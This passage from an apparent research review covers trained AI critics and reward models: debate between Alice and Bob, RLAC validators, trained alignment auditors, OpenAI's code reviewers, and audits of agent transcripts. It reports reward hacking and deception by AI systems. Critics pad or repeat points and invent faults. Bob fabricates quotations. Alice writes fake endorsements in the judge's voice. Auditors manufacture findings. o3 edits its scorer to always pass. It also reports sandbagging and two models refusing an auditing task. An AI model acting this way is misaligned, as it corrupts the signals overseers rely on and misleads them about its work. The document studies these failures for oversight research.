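With two points matched, one missing and one misstated, this is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. It would be 0.67 if the critic had left out the misstated point, so omitting a point is better than misstating it. When every sampled critique chooses the wrong answer, the critic also revises one of them using the checklist results, without being told which answer people preferred. If the revision chooses correctly, it restores the difference in rewards that GRPO needs.

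Li and colleagues compared the methods on 60,000 preference pairs. The scores are average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Reward for the choice only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

In this test, Wang and colleagues' method did no better than rewarding the choice alone. They had reported a 3.2-point advantage for their own 7B model, based on an average score of 64.8%. But the seven scores behind that figure average 63.4%, which reduces the advantage to 1.9 points.

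The model that scores the critiques needs continued training as the critic changes. When Li and colleagues stopped training the checklist writer early, the Gemma critic's average fell to 66.7%, below the average from rewarding the choice alone. Wang and colleagues likewise found that their bonus predictor became less accurate during training unless they kept updating it.

Better reasons also made the critic a better source of reward. Li and colleagues used their Gemma critics to train a small generator that initially scored 84.8% on IFEval, the instruction-following test. Its score fell to 83.7% with the critic trained only on choices and rose to 87.1% with the EnGRICH critic.

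A bonus for good reasons can itself lead to reward hacking, and Wang and colleagues document two cases. They first based the bonus on recall, the share of the human's points that the critique covered. The critic learned to list too many faults, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark scores. They switched to a measure that also penalizes extra points. After longer training, the critic began repeating the same point, and its bonus rose while its choices got worse. They then told the model that computes the similarity to check for repetition.

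EnGRICH's formula counts only points on the checklist, so it doesn't penalize a critic for inventing extra faults. Li and colleagues found that the critiques from EnGRICH were about as long as those from other methods, which is some evidence that the critic wasn't padding them. But they trained the critic for only one pass through the data, and the repetition that Wang and colleagues saw appeared late in training.

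## Critics rewarded for winning against the generator: debate and adversarial training

The critics described so far earned rewards by leading the generator to a better revision or by judging an answer correctly. Other researchers reward the critic for exposing a fault in the generator's answer or persuading a judge that the answer is wrong, and the generator loses whatever the critic gains. The critique is meant to make the generator's reward more accurate, so that the generator learns to write answers that withstand criticism.

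### Why reward a critic for attacking

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) argues that competition gives models an incentive to find and explain subtle flaws that a weaker judge would overlook. Training needs no answer key, because the judge's decision sets the reward. The paper also argues that debates between stronger models should produce more accurate judgments, but only if the models' skill at refuting arguments keeps pace with their skill at making them.

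However, this reward depends on what the judge believes rather than on what is true. Suppose the generator's median program is correct and the judge accepts a confident but false objection one time in ten. A critic that admits the program is correct earns almost nothing, while one that invents a fault earns 0.1 on average. The critic therefore does best by objecting to every answer with whichever objections the judge finds hardest to dismiss. Debate can improve the generator's reward only if real faults are easier to argue for than invented ones.

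### Alice, Bob and the judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) means training on rewards from a judge model, as Kim and colleagues did for writing tasks.

One model is trained in two roles. As Alice, it solves a math problem. As Bob, it reads the problem and Alice's solution and writes a critique. In each role it first reasons privately. A separate judge model then reads the solution and the critique and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in Alice's favor, and Bob's is the rest, so if six votes favor Alice, Alice receives 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

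Bob's default prompt includes instructions to be honest, confirm correct solutions, and raise only errors that change the answer. But Bob is rewarded only when the judge rejects the answer, and this reward outweighed the instructions. Early in training Bob often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end this was rare. A prompt to make the strongest case against Alice led to the same behavior.

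The trained model was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed. The problems resembled AIME competition problems, and the judge solved 66.7% of the validation set on its own. The trained model started slightly below this level but soon passed it, after which a weaker model was supervising a stronger one. Kenton and colleagues used the answer key only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that used it as the reward.

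### The effect on reward hacking

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with Bob's critique | 74.7% | Stays about level |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Stays about level |

Adding Bob closed 45% of the gap between the judge's reward and the answer key's, but that was a gain of only 2.1 points. The difference after the peak matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

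Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a decline in the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measure this ability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP is the number of right answers the judge approves, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it approves and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0. If 70 of 100 answers are right, a judge that approves all 70 and 10 of the 30 wrong ones scores 0.76. If the generator learns to get 25 of the wrong answers approved, the score falls to 0.35, although the judge is still correct on 75 of the 100 answers.

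Without Bob, the coefficient fell steadily while Alice's reward kept rising. Alice had learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of Bob, who did not take part in these runs, and did so in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. In one example, she made an unjustified assumption about the order in which a secretary types letters, wrote that Bob found the logic sound, added "Easy win", and gave the wrong answer, which the judge approved. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

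With Bob, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer and Alice did not develop these habits, though some solutions still contained shortcuts or claims that the problem was flawed.

Part of this difference may come from slower training. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate by three quarters, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Both changes would delay reward hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless. The three runs without Bob differ only in their random seeds, so they don't show how Alice alone would have done at the lower learning rate.

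Simpler remedies failed. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking, because the judge's preference depended on more than correctness. Asking Alice for short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and performance then declined faster. In preliminary runs, using a critic that wasn't trained alongside Alice worked no better than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that training both roles is essential, but they also cite an experiment in which optimizing the critic added little. That experiment selected the best of many samples instead of training.

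### What Bob learned

Bob often pointed out steps that Alice had skipped or failed to justify. In one problem, Alice calculated a minimum at a value that the variables could never reach. Bob explained this in fewer than 100 words, and the judge rejected the answer. Bob also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These objections occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. When Alice solved a problem about logarithms correctly, Bob claimed that the solution contradicted itself. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

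These debates worked only because Bob's critiques were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long critiques. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in their blog post about the experiment, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that Alice's accuracy collapsed in those runs. They note that Bob has a built-in advantage, since Bob can tailor a critique to Alice's solution while Alice has to prepare for any possible attack. The limit reduces this advantage but may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error properly.

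Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest. After training, they keep only Alice's first answer from the debate, so a false critique does no harm if Alice still learns to solve problems correctly. This is reasonable for training a generator, but it means the method doesn't aim to produce a critic whose feedback people could rely on.

Bob's behavior got worse when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob made up quotations from Alice's solutions, falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem and wrote in capital letters, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting Alice reply to the critique raised accuracy nearly to the level of debates with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the reply did not help.

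### Knowing the answer and convincing the judge

Bob's reward leveled off early in training. This could mean that Bob had stopped learning or that both sides were improving at the same rate, so Kenton and colleagues had versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training debate each other. Later versions of Bob beat earlier ones only during roughly the first quarter of training, while Alice kept improving until about 40% of the way through.

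To find out whether Bob could do better, they froze Alice and trained Bob with the answer key in two ways. One version rewarded Bob for correctly judging whether Alice's answer was right, and Bob learned to do this reasonably well on new problems. The other rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, which meant supporting Alice's right answers and refuting the wrong ones. This reward rose only slowly. The sizes of the two rewards aren't comparable because they measure different tasks, but the model evidently learned to recognize many wrong answers more readily than it learned to convince the judge.

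The reason is unknown. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its first assessment too rarely, but they did not examine the transcripts of these runs in detail. The task itself may also be hard, because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Pointing out a flaw may therefore not be enough, and the judge may have to solve the problem itself. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap in 2022, when their models detected flaws in summaries that they did not describe.

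### RLAC: an outside check on each reported fault

A critic can't gain reward by persuading a judge if something else decides whether the fault it names is real. In *RLAC* (Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have the critic name one likely fault, which a validator checks. If the fault is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

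This method suits tasks with too many requirements to check one by one. Let *R*(*a*, *c*) be 1 if answer *a* meets requirement *c*, and 0 if it doesn't. An answer is fully correct only if the smallest value of *R* over all the requirements is 1, so checking the requirement it is most likely to fail can replace checking them all. The critic learns to find that requirement. Training looks for

max over generators, min over critics, of the average *R*(*a*, *c*).

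With a perfect critic, this is the same as rewarding only answers that meet every requirement, but a real critic sometimes picks the wrong thing to check, so some faulty answers still earn the full reward.

Wu and colleagues first tested RLAC on short biographies. The critic identifies a sentence and states the allegedly false claim it contains. The validator confirms that the claim appears in that sentence, so the critic cannot invent a claim and attribute it to the generator. The validator then checks the claim against Wikipedia. Before training, one critic wrongly flagged the claim that Amina Wadud was a prominent Islamic scholar based in the United States. After training, it flagged the biography's claim that she led a Friday prayer in a mosque, stating that the prayer took place in a church hall.

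These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, with facts counted per biography:

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | – |
| General reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking every fact and needed less than a fifth as many checks. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, RLAC averaged 83.1% over three training runs, compared with 79.3% for checking every fact. The same method checked facts during training and produced the final scores, so some of the gain could come from the generator learning which false claims that method misses.

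Both the validator and the critic's training mattered. When random labels replaced the validator's decisions, Qwen3-4B's biographies ended up slightly less accurate than before training. With a fixed critic, the share of correct facts was as high as with RLAC, but partly because the generator included fewer facts. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 under RLAC.

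Late in training, the validator still rejected about 60% of the errors the trained critic reported, compared with about 80% for the fixed critic. The 60% rate is better than it sounds, because fewer than a fifth of the facts were wrong by then and the prompt required the critic to name an error every time. But a person who relied on these critiques without the validator would be misled most of the time.

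### What the validator requires

For code, the critic writes a test input meant to break the program. In one task, a function had to enlarge a drawing while keeping its contents, but the generator's program returned a blank canvas. The untrained critic tested it on an empty drawing, which couldn't reveal the fault. The trained critic used a drawing with filled pixels.

The validator, not the critic, determines the expected output. It runs the input through a reference program and checks whether the generator's program gives the same result. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote the reference programs, and Wu and colleagues kept only those that passed the dataset's original tests. Final scores were almost the same when GPT-4o wrote the reference programs.

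RLAC raised the average score on several coding benchmarks from 50.8 to 53.2 for the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 55.1 to 56.6 for the instruction-tuned version. Training on the dataset's ordinary tests raised the scores to 52.3 and 55.9, but used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs, compared with RLAC's 2,000 problems and 192,000 test runs. With a fixed critic, the share of tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. Training the critic had only a small effect on the generator. On the HumanEval benchmark, the instruction-tuned model scored 93.3% with the trained critic and 92.1% with the fixed one, a difference of two problems.

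Nobody scores critiques in either experiment, but both validators rely on a trusted source: Wikipedia, which people wrote, for the biographies, and programs that already solve the problems for the code. If a reference program is wrong, the generator can lose its reward for a correct program. Wu and colleagues expect RLAC to extend to stories and scientific writing, but a critique like "the villain has no motive" is much harder to check than a date or a program's output. The validator for such tasks would probably be another judge model, which a critic could learn to persuade.

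Like a verdict reward, the validator's decision does not depend on the critic's reasons. A critic that flags a wrong birthplace in a biography but supplies another wrong one still gets a reward of 1.

### Auditors that manufactured findings

The incentive to invent faults also appears when the critic examines a model's behavior instead of a single answer. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, a post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and look for hidden problems. For much of the training, they planted these problems through instructions in the target model's system prompt.

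They first scored each investigation separately. One reward measured how concerning the results looked, and the other, used on targets with a planted behavior, was all-or-nothing. The auditor learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. Under the first reward, it also began pressuring targets to confess.

Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same target in the same scenario. This reward was harder to exploit, but to keep false positives low, they also had to include targets with nothing planted in them. In the best version, such targets made up half of each training batch. The auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. Its realism score also rose from 4.6 to 14.0, although no separate reward encouraged realism.

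Pairwise comparison helped here but made reward hacking worse in the math experiments of Kenton and colleagues. This may be because a persuasive wrong solution can easily look better than a clumsy correct one, while two investigations of the same target give the judge evidence about the same facts. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

### What keeps a critic from inventing faults

Checking each reported fault is the most direct protection against false reports, but it does more to protect the generator than to deter the critic from making them. In RLAC, a false report doesn't lower the generator's reward, but it also earns the critic no less than reporting nothing, so the critic may as well guess. To learn when to report nothing, a critic needs cases in which reporting a fault earns less. Rosu and Wang created such cases with their fault-free targets. DeepSeek's meta-verifier does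 something similar by reducing the reward for analyses that contain invented faults.

Both remedies require knowledge from outside the contest. Rosu and Wang knew which targets they had left alone, and DeepSeek's meta-verifier learned from experts' scores. Debate training had no such source, so only the judge's skill and the word limit restrained Bob. A better judge reduces the reward for bluffing, but Bob still gets no reward for conceding that Alice is right unless the judge makes a mistake.

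For oversight, it would be better to reward the critic for convincing the judge of the truth, including when the generator's answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues tried this with the generator frozen. The reward required an answer key, and the critic still learned slowly.

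## OpenAI's code reviewer: a trained critic in daily use

Every fault a critic invents wastes its readers' time, and after enough of them people stop reading. OpenAI has trained two code critics for human readers. The first, CriticGPT, was a research model from 2024. The second is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and by October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

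### CriticGPT and the inserted bugs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into a program by ChatGPT and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. OpenAI asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then rated several critiques of the broken program. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used PPO to train the critic to score well under that model.

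The inserted bug gave contractors something definite to check, since a good critique had to mention it. Contractors agreed with one another less often when they compared critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on those comparisons did much worse in automated tests. Training with inserted bugs takes far more human labor than training with CTRL's unit tests, but it also works for code that has no tests.

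McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about fifty minutes reviewing each program. On programs with ChatGPT's own errors, raters preferred CriticGPT's critique to the contractor's 63% of the time. On programs with inserted bugs, they preferred it over 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs than the contractors did. The 63% figure is the better guide to ordinary use because the inserted bugs resemble CriticGPT's training data.

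ChatGPT, given only a prompt, also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, so part of the advantage came from the underlying model. But McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without the critic training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many inserted bugs. They attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews and unfamiliarity with particular software libraries, and they expect that some people could beat the models.

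CriticGPT invented bugs more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to mention the real bug, but also the more likely it was to include a false claim or a trivial complaint. To control this trade-off, McAleese and colleagues sampled 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + *k* × number of passages criticized.

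A larger *k* favors longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also report more bugs that don't exist. The team could adjust *k* without retraining the critic, but they did not know which value would be best for people who use the critiques to rate a model's answers.

Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques covered the serious problems about as well as CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working unaided. They often deleted CriticGPT's comments and less often added their own, so CriticGPT still found most of the problems.

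CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training examples that a contractor had rated as flawless, most of which contained no code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, second contractors gave ratings that low to 6% of the "flawless" examples. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only examples where CriticGPT reported a problem.

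### What the rest of the codebase adds

CriticGPT read short programs, mostly ones written in a single chat answer. Professional programmers usually review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Each change appears as a diff, a list of the lines added and removed. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain that most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but it hides how a change affects other files.

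Suppose a pull request changes the median function to return nothing instead of zero for an empty list. The diff looks harmless, but a reviewer with access to the whole repository can search for code that uses the function, find a file that adds the median to a running total, and run that file on an empty list to see whether it crashes. Running the code can confirm a suspected bug or rule it out before anyone has to read about it.

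OpenAI hired experienced software engineers to judge comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it found more important problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review, as part of GPT-5-Codex, made its comments even less likely to be wrong or unimportant. Trębacz and colleagues don't describe the reward, so it is unclear how much this training depended on human labels.

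### When a comment is worth making

OpenAI chose to accept a modest loss in bugs caught in return for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments that maximize

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

The cost of checking applies whether the comment is right or wrong, because the programmer has to find out which it is. Here are four comments with invented numbers, all in minutes of a programmer's time:

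| Comment | Chance it is correct | Saved if correct | Checking | Extra cost if false | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash on an empty list | 60% | 120 | 15 | 30 | +45 |
| Same, but hard to check | 60% | 120 | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Typo in a code comment | 95% | 2 | 3 | 5 | −1.35 |
| Possible leak of customer data | 5% | 3,000 | 60 | 30 | +61.5 |

The typo is almost certainly real but isn't worth mentioning, while the data leak is probably imaginary but is. Rearranging the formula gives the lowest probability at which a comment pays for itself:

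(checking + false alarm) ÷ (saved + false alarm).

This is 30% for the crash, 60% for the crash that takes an hour to check, and 3% for the data leak. The formula therefore favors caution about ordinary bugs but allows many false alarms about disasters.

OpenAI's broader preference for few false alarms comes from how people respond to the tool. The formula calculates each comment's value separately, but a programmer's trust depends on all the earlier comments. After wasting time on ten false alarms, a programmer may skip a correct comment or turn the reviewer off. Trębacz and colleagues call the balance they chose "an opinionated guess" and let programmers adjust it through written instructions for a project, from reporting only the most certain and critical bugs to reporting as much as possible.

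Checking whether a comment is right can take a long time. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) described several comments on Trębacz's own old code that looked wrong but proved right after an hour of digging. The hired engineers also found comments hard to judge because they weren't responsible for the code. Some of the comments counted as false alarms in OpenAI's evaluation may therefore have pointed to real bugs that the engineers failed to confirm.

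### Why the training reward should be a different critic

A code critic can also supply the reward for training the generator, as DeepSeek's verifier did for proofs. Trębacz and colleagues argue that this critic should be separate from the one people use. They want the training critic to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms, because no programmer has to read them. It can also use extra information, such as exactly what the program is supposed to do. A reviewer of real pull requests often has to guess what the programmer intended, and it loses trust if it is too confident in a wrong guess.

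They warn that a single critic used both to train the generator and to review code for people could fail at both jobs. A generator trained to score well with it might learn to write overly cautious or stylized code, which would be harder to review. Another reason to use separate critics is that a generator trained against the reviewer people rely on can learn which bugs that reviewer misses, which would make a clean review weaker evidence that the code is correct.

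False alarms matter in training, though, because the generator learns to avoid a way of writing correct code if the critic wrongly rejects it. Trębacz and colleagues offer their argument as a lesson from practice and don't report an experiment comparing one shared critic with two separate ones.

### Comments that led to changes

The reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead the author to change the code. On human-written pull requests, 53% of its comments lead to a change. More than 80% of the reactions that users leave on comments are positive. The reviewer now checks every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories, and Trębacz and colleagues credit it with stopping bugs that would have blocked product launches.

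The 46% is only a rough measure of how many comments identify real bugs. A code change is a more demanding test than a benchmark score, because someone had to decide that the comment was worth acting on, but it doesn't prove that the comment was correct. Developers often make the changes with Codex's help, and accepting a doubtful suggestion may be quicker than investigating it. They may also ignore a comment that is true but unimportant.

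The gap between 46% and 53% is also hard to interpret. Codex's code might contain fewer serious bugs, the reviewer might be worse at finding them, or people might take less care over code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both kinds of code and see no sign that oversight has meaningfully weakened. But this comparison covers only comments the reviewer made. The generator and the reviewer are the same model with different tasks, so they may miss the same bugs, and those bugs produce no comments to count. Later fixes would reveal some of them. Trębacz and colleagues say fewer merged pull requests now need such fixes, but give no figures.

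OpenAI also tested how much computation a review needs. It gave the newer reviewer different token budgets to find bugs that an earlier version had reported and people had confirmed. The newer reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the generator had used to write the code, which supports the idea that checking code can take less computation than writing it. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms. But when the budget was cut, detection fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people, so the saving in computation is less secure for the code that most needs automated review.

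The test contains only known bugs that an earlier model of the same kind found first. It therefore leaves out bugs that such reviewers tend to miss, which probably makes detection look better than it is. The test also can't count new bugs that the reviewer finds with a larger budget, because someone would have to check each one.

Trębacz said that programmers had begun to treat an approving review as a sign that code was safe to release. But OpenAI tuned the reviewer to raise few false alarms, accepting that it would miss some bugs, so an approval is weaker evidence that code is correct than a comment is that it has a bug.

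### Whether help makes people better at catching errors

Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries, and CriticGPT did the same for code. Later studies of other kinds of help are less encouraging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies in which people checked answers from a model they knew was usually but not always right. The simple oversight methods they tested gave no overall advantage. *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) notes that earlier work had found that just showing people a model's output was often ineffective.

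The largest test so far is *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), led by Sampura Research with coauthors from Berkeley, Stanford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. The team collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online workers on 3,957 questions. The questions came from eight datasets and included whether a robot's plan is dangerous, whether a model is lying, and whether a claim about a culture is true. The team chose tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, because help matters little if either is nearly always right.

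Some workers answered alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet in random order, each with a short rationale but without the model's confidence. A third group worked with Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. The workers could edit these answers and had to supply the rest. At least three people answered each question under each condition, and the most common answer counted as the group's. The figures are the percentages of questions that the groups answered correctly, with the result without help listed first.

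| Help | All questions | Questions the model got wrong | Questions the model got right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 62.5 → 61.7 | 36.7 → 20.6 | Up 7.3 points |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5 → 64.5 | 36.2 → 21.8 | Up 11.5 points |

Assisted groups did 16 points worse on the roughly 35% of questions that Sonnet got wrong and 7 points better on the rest, so overall accuracy barely changed. The losses matter more for oversight, because agreeing with a correct model adds little compared with catching an error, which adds information that the model doesn't have.

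Shi and colleagues measure this loss by imagining a perfect referee who picks the right answer whenever either the group or the model has it. The referee would score 78.0% with unassisted groups and about 72% with groups that saw Sonnet's candidates, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. Actual rules for choosing between the two answers did much worse than the referee. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human condition, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below using whichever source was better.

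Offering several candidates didn't solve the problem. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, workers who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about lying, and 16% on questions about which reply in a conversation a person had preferred. A random choice among three would be right a third of the time. The workers couldn't see Sonnet's ranking, so something about the wrong answers or their rationales must have appealed to them too. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and 84.9% with Gemini's smaller questions.

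These results don't prove that the help caused the change. Shi and colleagues collected data for the conditions in separate studies and have no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The workers also saw different model answers from those used for comparison. On two datasets, the comparison models could search the web and the assistants could not, which may explain some of the 26.3-point drop in accuracy with Sonnet's candidates on one of them.

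The help also didn't come from a trained critic, which can point to a specific fault for the reader to check. But most of the critics described earlier give a verdict too, and a reader who can't check a critic's reasons may follow the verdict anyway.

Shi and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to ask people for their own judgment before they see the model's, and the other is to show them evidence without a conclusion. In an earlier fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, showing evidence without a conclusion led people to rely on the model more appropriately. A critic could do this by listing the steps that need checking and leaving out its verdict.

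### False alarms in the logs of AI agents

Sometimes there is far too much material for people to check all of it, even with help. In August 2026, the independent evaluator METR published its investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, some of them millions of tokens long. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the material. They say METR warned that these models might have made errors that nobody caught.

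Hall and Thompson tested such auditors on logs that human reviewers had already labeled. The logs came from an earlier METR collection and recorded agents attempting software and research tasks. The auditors were general models, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and used METR's original prompt. Two other Claude models refused the task.

At a threshold where auditors flagged 5% of the harmless logs, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking and around 80% of sandbagging, where an agent hides what it can do. In one case that every auditor caught, OpenAI's o3 had edited the function that scored its work to always return a passing grade. The sandbagging result is less certain to apply in practice because researchers had told the models in most of those cases to sabotage a task.

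Because most logs are harmless, even a 5% false-positive rate produces many false alarms. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, cites 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. If auditors catch 98% of misbehavior and flag 5% of harmless logs, this ratio corresponds to misbehavior in about one log in thirty. If only one log in a thousand contained misbehavior, a million logs would yield 980 real catches and almost 50,000 false alarms, so people would have to read about fifty harmless logs for each real catch. Lowering the threshold to catch the remaining cases would add more false alarms.

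Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where nearly every case must be caught, but are very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is. An estimate can correct for false alarms without anyone having to identify them. With the same error rates, if the auditor flags a share *f* of the logs, the true share of misbehavior is

(*f* − 0.05) ÷ (0.98 − 0.05).

If the auditor flags 8% of logs, about 3.2% contain misbehavior. This estimate is reliable only if the auditor's error rates on new logs match those on the labeled ones. If the auditor flags 6% of harmless logs instead of 5%, the true share is 2.2%. A one-point error in the false-positive rate therefore changes the estimate by almost a third, and by a larger fraction when misbehavior is rarer.

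Training might reduce the false alarms. Rosu and Wang kept them low in their trained auditor by including targets with nothing to find, and harmless logs could serve the same purpose. Missed findings are a separate problem. *how good are slop vestigators* (2026), a post on the Alignment Forum, tested how well models investigate a swarm of AI agents. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29% with ten minutes to investigate, 38.8% with thirty and 48.6% with two hours. GPT-6 Astra did worse with two hours than with thirty minutes. When METR used GPT-5.6 Sol in its own investigation, it found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

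## Whether critics keep pace as generators improve

A critic keeps pace if it catches at least as large a share of a new generator's errors as it did of the old one's, without raising more false alarms. The limit on false alarms matters because any critic can catch more errors by objecting more often, as CTRL's critic did after its first stage of training.

### Old errors and new errors

Suppose a generator gets 40 of 100 problems wrong, making 30 careless slips and 10 subtle errors. A critic catches 90% of the slips and 20% of the subtle errors, and wrongly objects to 5% of correct answers. A better generator gets only 10 problems wrong, making 3 slips and 7 subtle errors, while the critic's rates stay the same.

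| Per 100 answers | Old generator | New generator |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 10 |
| Share of errors caught | 73% | 41% |
| Errors missed | 11 | 6 |
| False alarms | 3 | 4.5 |
| Share of objections that are right | 91% | 48% |

This critic would still score 73% on a test built from the old generator's answers, so the test would not show that half of its objections are now wrong. The number of missed errors has fallen, so the new generator with this critic is still safer than the old one if all errors do equal harm. But subtle errors may do more harm, especially if a model makes them on purpose.

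Researchers test critics on errors from older generators because those errors are already labeled. If a new generator is wrong 2% of the time, collecting 200 of its errors means checking about 10,000 answers with something more reliable than the critic. This is easy with an answer key, which *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* used to show that a fixed verifier missed more errors as the generator grew. Without a key, researchers can insert errors, but these may be easier to find than real ones. CriticGPT's lead over human reviewers was larger on inserted bugs than on bugs that occurred naturally in ChatGPT's code.

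When a critic falls behind, its developer can retrain it on the new generator's errors, as DeepSeek did for proofs and Kim and colleagues did for writing, or replace it with a newer model.

### ECHO: a critic that learns alongside the agent

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (January 2026) call a critic stale when its advice no longer fits the generator's mistakes. Their method, ECHO (Evolving Critic for Hindsight-Guided Optimization), updates the critic and generator together at every training step. The generator is an agent in four text environments: shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household chores (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and answering questions by searching for evidence (DeepSearch).

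Each training step runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts a task, and the environment's official scorer gives the attempt a score *s*₀ between 0 and 1.
2. The critic reads the task, the attempt and the score, and writes eight critiques.
3. The agent tries again eight times, each time with the task and one critique in its prompt, and the scorer gives each new attempt a score *s*₁.
4. GRPO makes the agent's better attempts more likely, along with the critiques that led to them.

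The agent's reward is *s*₁. The critic's reward is

ln( (1.1 − *s*₀) ÷ (1.1 − *s*₁) ).

The reward is positive when the score rises and negative when it falls, and it gives more weight to progress near the top of the scale. A rise from 0.1 to 0.15 earns 0.05, while a rise from 0.9 to 0.95 earns 0.29. Li and colleagues designed it this way because the last flaws in a nearly perfect attempt are the hardest to find, and a plain difference in scores would reward both rises equally.

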